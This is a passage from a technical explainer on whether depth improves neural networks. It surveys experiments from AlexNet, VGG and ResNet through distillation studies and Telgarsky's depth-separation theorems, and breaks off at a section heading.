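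Zeiler and Fergus improved AlexNet without adding a layer. They developed a way to project a neuron's output back onto the pixels that caused it, and the resulting pictures showed that the first layer's large, widely spaced filters were missing a lot of detail. Replacing the 11 by 11 filters, which moved four pixels at a time, with 7 by 7 filters that moved two cut the top-5 error from 18.1% to 16.5%. Widening layers 3 to 5 cut it further, to 16.0%.

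The same pictures suggest that layer 2 responds to corners and patches of colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards. The later layers were also more useful for other tasks. Zeiler and Fergus froze the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to the outputs of one layer at a time, using Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Accuracy was 25% with layer 1, 46% with layer 3, 66% with layer 5 and 72% with layer 7. However, layer 1 had been trained to feed seven more layers, so its low score doesn't show how well a one-layer network could do if trained for the task.

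### Adding layers on a fixed budget

A better test adds layers without adding parameters. *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network* (Eigen, Rolfe and colleagues, 2013) does this by using the same filters in every layer after the first. With 64 feature maps and eight layers after the first, an ordinary network of this design has 348,746 parameters. The version that reuses its filters has 90,250, whether it applies them once or eight times.

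They trained these networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on pictures of house numbers. Adding layers lowered the error on both, even though the number of weights stayed the same. The exception was CIFAR-10 at eight layers, where the network overfit, with test error rising while training error kept falling. Among ordinary networks with a fixed number of weights, deep and narrow ones also tended to beat shallow and wide ones.

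Width itself hardly mattered in these experiments. A network with three separate layers of 71 maps and one that used a single layer of 108 maps three times both had about 195,000 parameters, and pairs like this performed about equally well. Wider layers may have helped Cireşan's group because they also had more weights. But Eigen and colleagues controlled for the number of weights and not for computation, since reusing a layer eight times takes eight times the computation of using it once.

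*Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (He and Sun, 2014) controlled for computation in experiments on ImageNet. He and Sun started with a network of five convolutional and three fully connected layers and replaced some of the convolutional layers with deeper stacks that needed about the same computation. Two 2 by 2 filters applied one after the other cover the same patch as one 3 by 3 filter. With 256 input and 256 output feature maps, the single layer has 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights and the pair has 2 × 4 × 256 × 256 = 524,288. Replacing the single layer with the pair therefore adds a layer and a ReLU, keeps the receptive field the same, and slightly reduces both the weights and the computation.

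| Convolutional layers | Change from the starting network | Computation | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 8 | Three 3 × 3 layers become six 2 × 2 layers | 0.96 | 14.9% |
| 9 | Also, one 5 × 5 layer becomes two 3 × 3 layers | 0.98 | 13.9% |
| 11 | Also, one 5 × 5 layer becomes four 2 × 2 layers instead | 0.99 | 13.3% |
| 8 | Three layers of 256 maps become six, mostly of 160 maps | 1.00 | 14.8% |
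| 11 | Three layers of 256 maps become nine, mostly of 128 maps | 1.00 | 14.7% |

Going from 5 to 11 convolutional layers, with the same computation and receptive field, cut the top-5 error by 2.6 points, about a third of a single AlexNet's lead over the runner-up in 2012. This is good evidence that depth helps on photographs. Trading width for depth also worked, but nine narrow layers gained hardly more than six.

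He and Sun also found improvements unrelated to depth. They moved some of the layers behind an extra pooling step, which allowed a much wider layer with the same amount of computation, and they changed where the network shrinks its feature maps. These changes lowered the error of the network with 11 convolutional layers from 13.3% to 12.0%. After longer training, the final network had an error of 11.8%, compared with 16.0% for their own copy of AlexNet, which needed 1.4 times as much computation in its convolutional layers.

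### From 11 layers to 19

The best-known depth experiment came from Oxford. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) used 3 by 3 filters throughout and increased the depth from 11 layers to 19. Small filters make this depth practical because they need fewer weights. Three 3 by 3 layers cover the same 7 by 7 patch as one 7 by 7 layer, but with C feature maps they need 27C² weights instead of 49C². The networks are usually called VGG, after the research group's name. In the table, "fixed size" means that the group shrank every training image to the same size, and "varied size" means that it rescaled each one at random.

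| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 error, fixed size | Top-1 error, varied size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 133 | 29.6% | |
| 13 | 133 | 28.7% | |
| 16, three of them with 1 × 1 filters | 134 | 28.1% | 27.3% |
| 16, all convolutions 3 × 3 | 138 | 27.0% | 25.6% |
| 19 | 144 | 27.3% | 25.5% |

Going from 11 to 16 layers lowered the top-1 error by 2.6 points, but going from 16 to 19 gave no further improvement. Varying the size of the training images, without changing depth, lowered the error by 1.4 points with 16 layers and 1.8 with 19. The two 16-layer networks help separate the effect of depth from that of receptive field. A 1 by 1 filter adds a layer and a ReLU but covers no neighbouring pixels. Adding three such layers to the 13-layer network lowered the error by 0.6 points, and replacing them with 3 by 3 layers lowered it by another 1.1. Much of the benefit of the three 3 by 3 layers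 therefore came from their larger receptive field.

The number of weights barely changed across the series, but the computation rose from about 7.6 billion multiply-adds per image to 19.6 billion. So the series alone can't show whether the added depth or the added computation improved accuracy.

In a more telling side experiment, Simonyan and Zisserman took the 13-layer network and replaced each pair of 3 by 3 layers with one 5 by 5 layer, which has the same receptive field. The resulting eight-layer network's top-1 error was 7 points higher. If it kept the same numbers of feature maps, it had about 11 million convolutional weights and did about 9 billion multiply-adds, compared with 9 million and 11 billion for the deeper network. These budgets are close, so most of the 7-point gap seems to come from depth. He and Sun found a gap of only 3.6 points from a similar replacement. Simonyan and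 Zisserman give only one figure for the shallower network and leave out its training error, so it's hard to tell why the gaps differ.

Depth can't explain most of the gap in error between VGG and AlexNet, though. The 11-layer network, the shallowest of the VGG series, had a top-5 error of 10.4%, against 18.2% for a single AlexNet. Three extra layers are unlikely to have cut the error by 7.8 points when the next five cut it by 1.6. The 11-layer network also did about ten times as much computation as AlexNet, because it applies its small filters at every pixel, while AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time.

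### The winners from 2010 to 2015

People often illustrate the importance of depth with the list of contest winners. The error rates up to 2014 come from the official results in Russakovsky and colleagues and are for entries trained only on the contest's images.

| Year | Winner | Layers | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | No deep network | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | No deep network | 25.8% |
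| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 8 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Probably 8 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 22 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 152 | 3.57% |

Clarifai was Matthew Zeiler's company, and the networks Zeiler had published with Fergus had eight layers, so the 4.7-point fall in error in 2013 probably involved no extra depth. The error fell by another 5.0 points in 2014, with 14 more layers, and by 3.1 points in 2015, with 130 more. The 2015 drop was nearly half of the remaining error.

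The entries also averaged the predictions of several networks, which makes some of the individual networks look better than they were. GoogLeNet's 6.7% error came from averaging seven networks, and a single one had 7.9%. The best single VGG network, tested after the contest, had an error of 7.0% with fewer layers than GoogLeNet.

GoogLeNet also differs from AlexNet in more than depth. At each stage, it applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters side by side and stacks the resulting maps. To limit the computation, it first uses 1 by 1 filters to reduce the number of maps. For example, a 5 by 5 layer with 256 input maps and 256 output maps has about 1.6 million weights. Reducing the input to 64 maps first brings the total to about 426,000 and adds a layer. By He and Sun's count, GoogLeNet needed about a tenth of the computation of the 16-layer VGG network in its convolutional layers. GoogLeNet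 won with more depth and much less computation, but it also arranged its filters differently.

### Why deeper networks began to train worse

VGG stopped improving at 19 layers, and He and Sun had found a similar limit. They added layers to their network, which had nine convolutional layers, and let the computation grow. The top-5 error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% with four extra layers, then rose to 13.6% with eight extra layers.

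In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that adding layers to a plain network could increase its error, which they called the degradation problem. On ImageNet, a plain network with 34 layers had a top-1 error of 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for one with 18 layers. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 56 layers also had a higher error than one with 20.

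The obvious suspect is overfitting, but these deeper networks did worse on their training images as well as on new ones.

This is odd, because the deeper network could always do at least as well. If we insert 16 more layers into the trained 18-layer network and set their weights so that each layer copies its input to its output, the resulting 34-layer network has exactly the same training error. Good weights for the deeper network therefore exist, but training fails to find them. The universal approximation theorem likewise guarantees that good weights exist, but not that training will find them.

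Vanishing gradients alone did not explain the problem either, because Kaiming He and colleagues used batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google had introduced earlier in 2015. For each feature map, the network computes the average and standard deviation of the outputs over the current batch of training images, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. If a neuron outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies them by one learned number and adds another, in case a different scale or average works better.

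Glorot and Bengio's formula sets the size of the signals only at the start of training, while batch normalisation keeps correcting it throughout. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that batch normalisation let an image network reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps, without added depth. Kaiming He and colleagues found that error signals in their plain 34-layer network kept a healthy size all the way back to the first layers, yet the network still trained worse than the 18-layer one. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the reason open.

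### Residual connections

Their remedy follows from the copying argument. If extra layers should at worst copy their input, the designer can build the copying in. A residual connection carries the input x of a small block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output:

y = F(x) + x

In a residual block, F is what the layers compute, usually two convolutions with a ReLU between them. The layers only need to learn a correction to the input x. To make a plain block copy its input, training has to find weights that reproduce every feature map exactly, while in a residual block it only has to push the weights to zero. Eigen and colleagues had used a related trick two years earlier, setting the starting weights of every added layer so that it copied its input. Some of their deepest networks had trouble learning from ordinary random starting weights.

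The equation also shows how the error signal changes as it travels backward. With one number per layer, a plain block has slope F′(x) and a residual block has slope F′(x) + 1. If F′ is 0.1 in each of eight blocks, the plain network multiplies the error signal by 0.1⁸, or one hundred-millionth, while the residual network multiplies it by 1.1⁸, or about 2.1. Even if every F′ is −0.1, the residual network's factor is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. For two residual blocks where F′ is a and b, the product is (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, and the 1 is the part of the signal that reaches the start without passing through any weights.

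This argument explains why residual networks resist vanishing gradients, but it can't fully explain why they solved the degradation problem, because the gradients in the plain 34-layer network had not vanished. Kaiming He and his colleagues preferred the explanation that small corrections are easier to learn, and they supported it by finding that the trained blocks generally made small changes to their inputs.

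| Top-1 error | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The plain and residual networks in each row have the same depth, width, number of weights and practically the same computation. Residual connections made no difference at 18 layers, but cut the error by 3.5 points at 34. With them, going from 18 to 34 layers cut the error by 2.9 points, though it also doubled the computation. Without them, the extra layers raised the error by 0.6 points. The improvement here therefore can't be credited to depth or better training alone, because it required both the extra layers and the connections.

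The 152-layer network in Microsoft's winning entry also took fairly little computation, at 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image compared with 19.6 billion for the 19-layer VGG network. It used blocks in which a 1 by 1 layer reduced 256 feature maps to 64, a 3 by 3 layer processed those, and another 1 by 1 layer restored the 256. The three layers had about 70,000 weights, slightly fewer than two 3 by 3 layers with 64 maps.

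Kaiming He and colleagues overstated the role of depth when they wrote that a 28% relative improvement on COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in pictures, was "solely due to" their extremely deep representations. Their networks also had residual connections and batch normalisation, which VGG lacked. Other researchers later tested residual networks that are wide instead of deep, and shallow networks trained to imitate deep ones.

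Residual connections also reduce the degradation problem but don't eliminate it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compares simplified networks with 32 and 44 layers. The extra 12 layers made the training loss 3.5 times worse in plain networks and 1.5 times worse in residual ones. Larger learning rates did not work for the plain 44-layer network, so it was trained with one ten times smaller than the others used. Slower learning may therefore explain some of its higher loss after a fixed amount of training.

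### More images for the same network

Zeiler and Fergus tested the same eight-layer network with different training data. They first trained it from scratch on Caltech-101, which Li had built before ImageNet, using 30 images per category, or about 3,000 in all. It classified 46.5% of the test images correctly. Then they took the network trained on ImageNet, kept its first seven layers fixed, and trained only a new output layer on the same 3,000 images. Accuracy rose to 86.5%. The best earlier result, from a system with hand-designed features, was 84.3%.

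Eight layers therefore helped very little without enough images. The same network scored 38 points below the older methods on the small collection, but 2 points above them after it was trained on ImageNet. No change in depth in this section had as large an effect, except for Zeiler and Fergus's dubious four-layer network.

Adding images beyond the competition's training set helped much less. The Toronto network that was pretrained on the full ImageNet, which has about twelve times as many images, beat a single AlexNet by only 1.6 points. Even if the extra images produced all of that gain and the network's extra layer none, each doubling of the data added less than half a point. Outside data cut the error of Clarifai's 2013 entry from 11.7% to 11.2%.

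The Toronto group's results on a larger version of ImageNet, with 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories, also suggest that the advantage over older methods did not keep growing with the data. The network, again with one extra layer, had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published alternative. That is about a third lower, as it was on the 2010 contest's images, where the figures were 17.0% and 25.7%. But the larger version had ten times as many categories and fewer images in each, so it isn't a clean test of more data.

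### How deep is a residual network?

A signal in a residual network can skip blocks, so counting layers may overstate how deep the network is. Andreas Veit and others argued in 2016 that such a network behaves like a collection of many shallower ones. The 34-layer network has 16 blocks, and the signal can go through the two layers in each block or around them. There are therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes from input to output. The average route goes through 8 of the blocks, which contain 16 layers, plus the first and last layers of the network, which every route includes.

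Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, use this average route length, here 18, to measure effective depth. They trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and batch normalisation throughout, and ran each one five times.

| Network | Layers | Effective depth | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11 | 11 | 132 | 69.1% |
| VGG-13 | 13 | 13 | 133 | 70.3% |
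| VGG-16 | 16 | 16 | 138 | 71.5% |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 19 | 144 | 71.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 10 | 11.7 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 18 | 21.8 | 73.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 26 | 25.6 | 76.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 72.4% |

The number of weights doesn't explain the ranking, since GoogLeNet beat VGG-19 with a twentieth as many. Depth explains it better, with a correlation with accuracy of 0.94 for the plain layer count and 0.93 for effective depth. These correlations are too close to show which measure is the better guide, as Fischer and Pitts acknowledge. They also weighted each route through the network by how much of the error signal it carries, which reduced the effective depth by 12 to 17% because short routes carry more of the signal.

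A bigger problem is the networks' low accuracy. All eight got between 69% and 76% of the test images right, while Krizhevsky and colleagues mention a four-layer network that reached 89% on the same collection in 2012. Something in the shared training settings evidently lowered the eight networks' accuracy, and the ranking might be different if each had been trained well.

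## Can a shallow network match a deep one?

Some of the networks that Fischer and Pitts ranked may have done badly only because of how they were trained. A shallow network may likewise do worse than a deep one because training failed to find good weights, or because no setting of its weights can do what the deep network does. The universal approximation theorem rules out the second reason only if the hidden layer can be as large as necessary. In practice, the question is whether a shallow network can match a deep one that has about the same number of weights.

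### Speech recognition before 2012

Speech researchers compared shallow and deep networks before AlexNet. Many of them used TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences with 462 speakers for training and 24 for the main test. A program cuts the sound into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds and describes each slice with a list of numbers. The neural network takes in several neighbouring slices, usually 11, and estimates which speech sound, or phone, the middle one belongs to. A hidden Markov model then turns these estimates into a sequence of phones. The phone error rate is roughly the share of phones that come out wrong. Older systems used mixtures of bell curves instead of a neural network.

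In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton pretrained networks layer by layer and reached an error of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method. A second hidden layer helped a lot, but the gains levelled off after about four layers. Each added layer also added weights, so these results don't separate the effect of depth from that of size. In *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks*, they then compared ways of arranging 2,048 hidden neurons. Two layers of 1,024 or four layers of 512 did better than a single layer.

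*Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling* (Mohamed, Hinton and Penn, 2012) reports error rates of 24.5% with one layer and 23.6% with four. Judging by the layer sizes, the shallow network had about 1.26 million weights and the deep one 1.10 million, so the deep network did better with slightly fewer weights. But the gain was only 0.9 points on a test of 192 sentences. Pretraining lowered the error by about one point, and using a less processed description of the sound lowered it by about 1.7.

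The benefit of depth also depended on the training method. In the *Acoustic Modeling* experiments, extra layers helped only in pretrained networks. In the 2012 experiments, a second layer lowered the error somewhat even without pretraining, but a third did not lower it further.

The effect of depth was much larger on a harder task. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Their network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and learned from 309 hours of speech. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) report in a summary with the same title that a network with one hidden layer and the same number of weights had an error rate five points higher.

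If that comparison used the same test, the shallow network had an error of about 23.5%, four points below the older method. Depth would then account for slightly more than half of the improvement. The rest came from using a neural network at all and from training it to distinguish 9,304 finely divided sounds instead of the 183 used on TIMIT.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that pretraining improved the telephone speech results by less than one point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers. With hundreds of hours of labelled speech, deep networks no longer needed pretraining. Networks with one hidden layer had been used for speech since about 1990, but they did not beat Gaussian mixture models by enough to replace them.

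All these shallow networks learned from the same labels as the deep ones, so we can't tell from their worse results whether good weights existed and training missed them, or no such weights existed.

### Training a shallow network to copy a deep one

Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, separated the two explanations by training shallow networks to imitate deep ones. The method has three steps:

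1. Train a deep network, or several, on labelled examples in the usual way. This is the teacher.
2. Run many examples through the teacher without their labels, and record the score it gives to every category before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. Train the shallow network, the student, to produce the same scores, using backpropagation and the squared difference as the error.

The scores contain more information than a label. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph scores of 9 for dog, 6 for wolf and 0 for truck, which softmax turns into about 95%, 5% and 0.01%. The label "dog" leaves out that the picture looks far more like a wolf than a truck. If the student's scores are 8, 6 and 1, they differ from the teacher's by 1, 0 and 1, and half the sum of the squared differences is 1.

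Very wide students took weeks to train, even on a GPU. Each TIMIT example had 1,845 numbers, so a hidden layer of 400,000 neurons needed 738 million weights. Ba and Caruana inserted 250 linear neurons before the wide layer, which reduced this to about 100 million. The added layer does not make the student effectively deeper, because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one.

| Network | Learned from | Weights (millions) | Phone error |
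|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 8,000 | Labels | 12 | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer of 400,000 | Labels | 180 | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 | Labels | 12 | 21.9% |
| One convolutional layer, then three of 2,000 | Labels | 13 | 19.5% |
| Teacher: nine convolutional networks averaged | Labels | 125 | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer of 8,000 | Teacher | 12 | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer of 400,000 | Teacher | 180 | 20.0% |

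The smaller student slightly beat the network with three hidden layers, which had the same number of weights and the same 1.1 million training examples. So a shallow network of that size can represent a function as good as the one the deeper network learned, although ordinary training on labels had not found one. Ba and Caruana concluded that depth "may make learning easier, but may not always be essential".

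The comparison favours the student, though, because the network with three hidden layers was trained only on labels. It might also have improved by copying the teacher, but the published table doesn't include one trained that way. The wider student had about 14 times as many weights as the single convolutional network and still did half a point worse. Training a student also requires a teacher, and the teacher here was deep.

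Ba and Caruana's results on photographs were weaker. Fully connected networks did badly on CIFAR-10 at any depth, so the researchers gave the student network one convolutional layer before its wide layer. They also added a million unlabelled images to the 50,000 training images.

The student had an error of 14.2%, compared with 21.8% for a similar network trained on labels and 12.0% for the single deep network. Copying closed most of the gap to the deep network, but the student had about 70 million weights, more than 30 times as many.

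### The same test with equal weights

In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras, Caruana and colleagues (2016) repeated the photograph experiment with tighter controls. They answer the title's question in the abstract with "Yes, they do."

A student network's poor accuracy proves little if the network was badly trained, so the group put a lot of work into training. An automatic search chose the learning rate, starting weights and layer widths separately for each kind of student. The teacher averaged 16 networks, each with eight convolutional layers, and classified 93.8% of the test images correctly. The students had between 1 million and 31.6 million weights, and all learned from the same altered copies of the training images.

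| Student | 1 million weights | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Two hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Three convolutional layers | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
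| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The figures are accuracies on the test images, and each convolutional student also had one fully connected hidden layer. Convolution made the biggest difference. Among the largest students, adding one convolutional layer to a network with a single hidden layer raised accuracy by 17.5 points, and adding three more raised it by another 4.9. Without convolution, depth hardly helped, and students with five hidden layers did worse than students with two.

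Among convolutional students, depth mattered more than size. The smallest student with two convolutional layers beat the largest student with one, which had over 30 times as many weights. This is good evidence that, at least within this range, adding weights to a network with a single convolutional layer cannot make up for its lack of depth.

Urban and colleagues also trained the students with 10 million weights directly on labels. The gap between networks with one and four convolutional layers was 7.2 points, compared with 5.3 when the students copied the teacher. So training on labels accounted for about a quarter of the shallow network's disadvantage. The rest may come from a limit on what the shallow network can represent with 10 million weights, or from a training problem that copying does not fix.

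The experiment held the number of weights equal, but not the amount of computation, so the students with more convolutional layers probably did more arithmetic. They also combined small patterns into larger ones before the fully connected layer, which a student with one convolutional layer cannot do. Adding layers soon helped less. The fourth convolutional layer added only 0.3 points to the largest students, and the best student with four came within 0.2 points of the best single network with eight.

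### Wide residual networks

By 2016, networks trained on CIFAR-10 had up to 1,202 layers, and some researchers began to ask whether most of those layers were needed. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) suspected that many blocks in a very deep residual network might contribute little, because the signal can go around any block through its residual connection and nothing forces the block to learn anything useful.

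"Wide Residual Networks" (2016) made residual networks shallower and multiplied the number of feature maps in each layer by a widening factor. The number of weights grows with the square of this factor. A 3 by 3 layer with 16 input maps and 16 output maps has 2,304 weights, and a widening factor of 10 raises this to 230,400.

| Convolutional layers | Widening factor | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
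|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 11.0 | 4.81% | 22.07% |
| 16 | 10 | 17.1 | 4.56% | 21.59% |
| 22 | 8 | 17.2 | 4.38% | 21.22% |
| 28 | 10 | 36.5 | 4.17% | 20.50% |
| 40 | 4 | 8.9 | 4.97% | 22.89% |
| 40 | 8 | 35.7 | 4.66% | |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a wide network with 16 layers was about as accurate as a thin one with 1,001 layers and a similar number of weights. The wide network trained several times faster because GPUs handle wide layers best. Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that the power of residual networks lies mainly in the residual blocks, and that depth is "supplementary".

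The paper's table does not fully support that conclusion. With about 17 million weights, the 22-layer network beat the 16-layer one on both datasets. With about 36 million, the 28-layer network beat the 40-layer one. The better network in each pair had between 20 and 30 layers. The differences are small, since 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is 18 test images, but they do not suggest that fewer layers are always as good. Even the 16-layer network has twice as many layers as AlexNet. The experiment shows that extra width can replace layers beyond about 30, up to 1,000, but nobody had networks that deep in 2012.

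*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tests shallower networks that put several residual functions side by side in each block. All the networks compared had 1.7 million weights. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network had an error of 6.42%, about the same as two 110-layer versions (6.37% and 6.61%). An eight-layer network did worse, with an error of 7.37%.

### Deep networks with short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that so many layers could be dispensable because a residual network is a collection of many paths. Fischer and Pitts's effective depth is based on this idea.

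"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" (2016) tested the effect of deleting layers from trained networks. In a plain VGG-style network with 15 layers, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. In a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks, deleting one block made almost no difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the feature maps. Deleting ten blocks left about a thousandth of the paths through the network (the paper gives a millionth, apparently by mistake) and raised the error to about 20%. That is roughly three times the usual error, but far better than guessing.

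Next they measured how much of the error signal reaches the first layer along paths of different lengths. The signal on a single path shrank exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. Long paths are far more numerous than short ones, so the total for each length depends on both facts. Suppose each block passes on a quarter of the signal. The total from paths through k of the 54 blocks is then proportional to

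(number of ways to choose k blocks out of 54) × 0.25ᵏ.

The estimated contribution is largest for paths through about 11 blocks, or 22 layers, and nearly all of the total comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. The estimate assumes that the contributions add up without cancelling. It agrees with the measurements, in which most of the signal came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, even though only about one path in 200 is that short.

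On this account, residual connections provide enough short routes that training does not need the long ones, rather than carrying the signal intact through 110 layers. This would explain why wide networks with 16 to 28 layers do so well.

Veit and colleagues' result doesn't show that a shallow network could compute everything a 110-layer one does. The paths share their weights, so a block on a short path also processes the output of earlier blocks. Deleting a block after training mostly tests whether the other blocks still work without it. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that their result is in tension with the fact that adding layers to residual networks improves accuracy. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two, arguing that the mix of effective paths changes during training, mostly through the scaling factors in batch normalisation. Very deep networks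 would then be easy to train and still gain from their depth.

Even if the short paths do all the work, paths of 10 to 34 layers are longer than anything in AlexNet.

### Twelve layers, and no convolution

"Non-deep Networks" (2021) described a network with only 12 layers and several parallel branches that classified more than 80% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly on its first guess. The 34-layer residual network from 2015 managed about 75%, so the very deep networks of that year were not necessary for that level of accuracy. But the 12-layer network benefited from six more years of progress in training methods. It also needed several times as much computation as deeper networks of similar accuracy, so depth still gave better accuracy for the same amount of computation.

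In 2023, Gregor Bachmann and colleagues pretrained fully connected networks on millions of ImageNet photographs for "Scaling MLPs". The networks then classified about 95% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, compared with less than 75% for Urban's students without convolution. With enough data, a network can apparently learn much of what convolution builds in. The result is weaker evidence about depth, because these networks had up to a dozen residual blocks, each with more than one layer. They also remained far behind convolutional networks on ImageNet.

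## Why would depth help, in theory?

In the experiments by Urban and colleagues, a network with one convolutional layer could not match one with four, even with 30 times as many weights. Better training might still have closed the gap, and no experiment can rule that out. A depth separation theorem can rule it out for a particular function, by proving that a deep network of modest size can compute the function and that no shallow network of reasonable size can, whatever its weights. Theorists have proved several of these theorems since 2015. But they chose the functions to make the proofs work, so it isn't clear that the functions have much in common with tasks like recognising a dog.

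### Ten folds with twenty neurons

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave the simplest example. The network has a single input x between 0 and 1. Its first hidden layer has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the next layer takes in the combination

T(x) = 2h₁ − 4h₂.

Up to x = 0.5, only the first neuron is active, and T rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 2. Beyond that, the second neuron changes the slope to 2 − 4 = −2, and T falls back to 0. The graph looks like a tent. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6, so the layer in effect folds the line in half.

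The second hidden layer applies the same tent to the output of the first, the third applies it to the output of the second, and so on. (Telgarsky wraps each tent in another ReLU, which changes nothing for inputs between 0 and 1, so the counts below leave it out.)

| x | One tent | Two tents | Three tents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2/8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
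| 4/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5/8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6/8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each fold doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, because the later layers act on both halves of the folded line in the same way. After k folds, the graph is a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces, and the network has used 2k neurons.

In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU bends the graph at one point, so m neurons give at most m + 1 linear pieces. A sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces therefore needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 neurons. For k = 10, that is 1,023 neurons, while the deep network uses 20. Counting weights and biases, the shallow network has about 3,070 parameters and the deep one has 61.

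Adding two piecewise linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while feeding one into the other can multiply them. If f and g each have 10 pieces, f + g has at most 20 and f(g(x)) can have 100. A wider layer adds more functions together, while a deeper network feeds more functions into one another.

Small shallow networks also do poorly at approximating the sawtooth. Telgarsky showed this using 2ᵏ evenly spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. With k = 10, the deep network gets all 1,024 points right. A shallow network with 100 neurons has at most 101 pieces, and each piece can switch between the two answers only a couple of times. Most of the points therefore fall in stretches where the network gives the same answer while the labels keep alternating. By Telgarsky's formula, the shallow network gets at least 20% of the points wrong.

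The same formula covers shallower networks with several hidden layers. Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) extended the result to more kinds of network, including convolutional networks with max pooling, and measured the average error over all inputs instead of over a chosen set of points. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons can approximate closely. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 neurons, while the theorem rules out only shallower networks with up to 1,024. The deep network is first the smaller of the two at k = 13, where it has 4,402 layers, so the theorem has little bearing on AlexNet, which has eight.

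### What the folds cost

The sawtooth is also very jagged. With ten tents its slope is 1,024, so moving x by a thousandth can change the output from 0 to 1. The correct label for a photograph doesn't change this rapidly, since a photo of a dog still shows a dog when it gets slightly brighter.

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, question whether the sawtooth shows a benefit of depth at all. They measure a network's size by its weights instead of its number of neurons. Roughly, they multiply the absolute values of the weights along each route from input to output, then add up the products. By this measure, a network that computes the ten-tent sawtooth has a size of at least 1,023 × 1,024, or about a million, at any depth. They prove that for ReLU networks with one input, extra layers can at most halve the size needed to compute a function.

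The folding depends on the large weights. If each tent is only half as high, the second layer returns its input unchanged, and further layers add no new pieces.

The right measure depends on the question. The number of neurons and weights determines how much memory and arithmetic a network needs, and a deep network needs far fewer neurons and weights to compute the sawtooth. The size of the weights can matter more for how well a network generalises to new examples, and by that measure depth's advantage on the sawtooth disappears. For functions with more than one input, Nakhleh and Nowak agree that a second hidden layer makes a real difference, because it can compute certain pyramid-shaped functions with weights of finite total size, which a single hidden layer cannot do at any width. They do not know whether a third hidden layer adds anything.

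### Two layers against three

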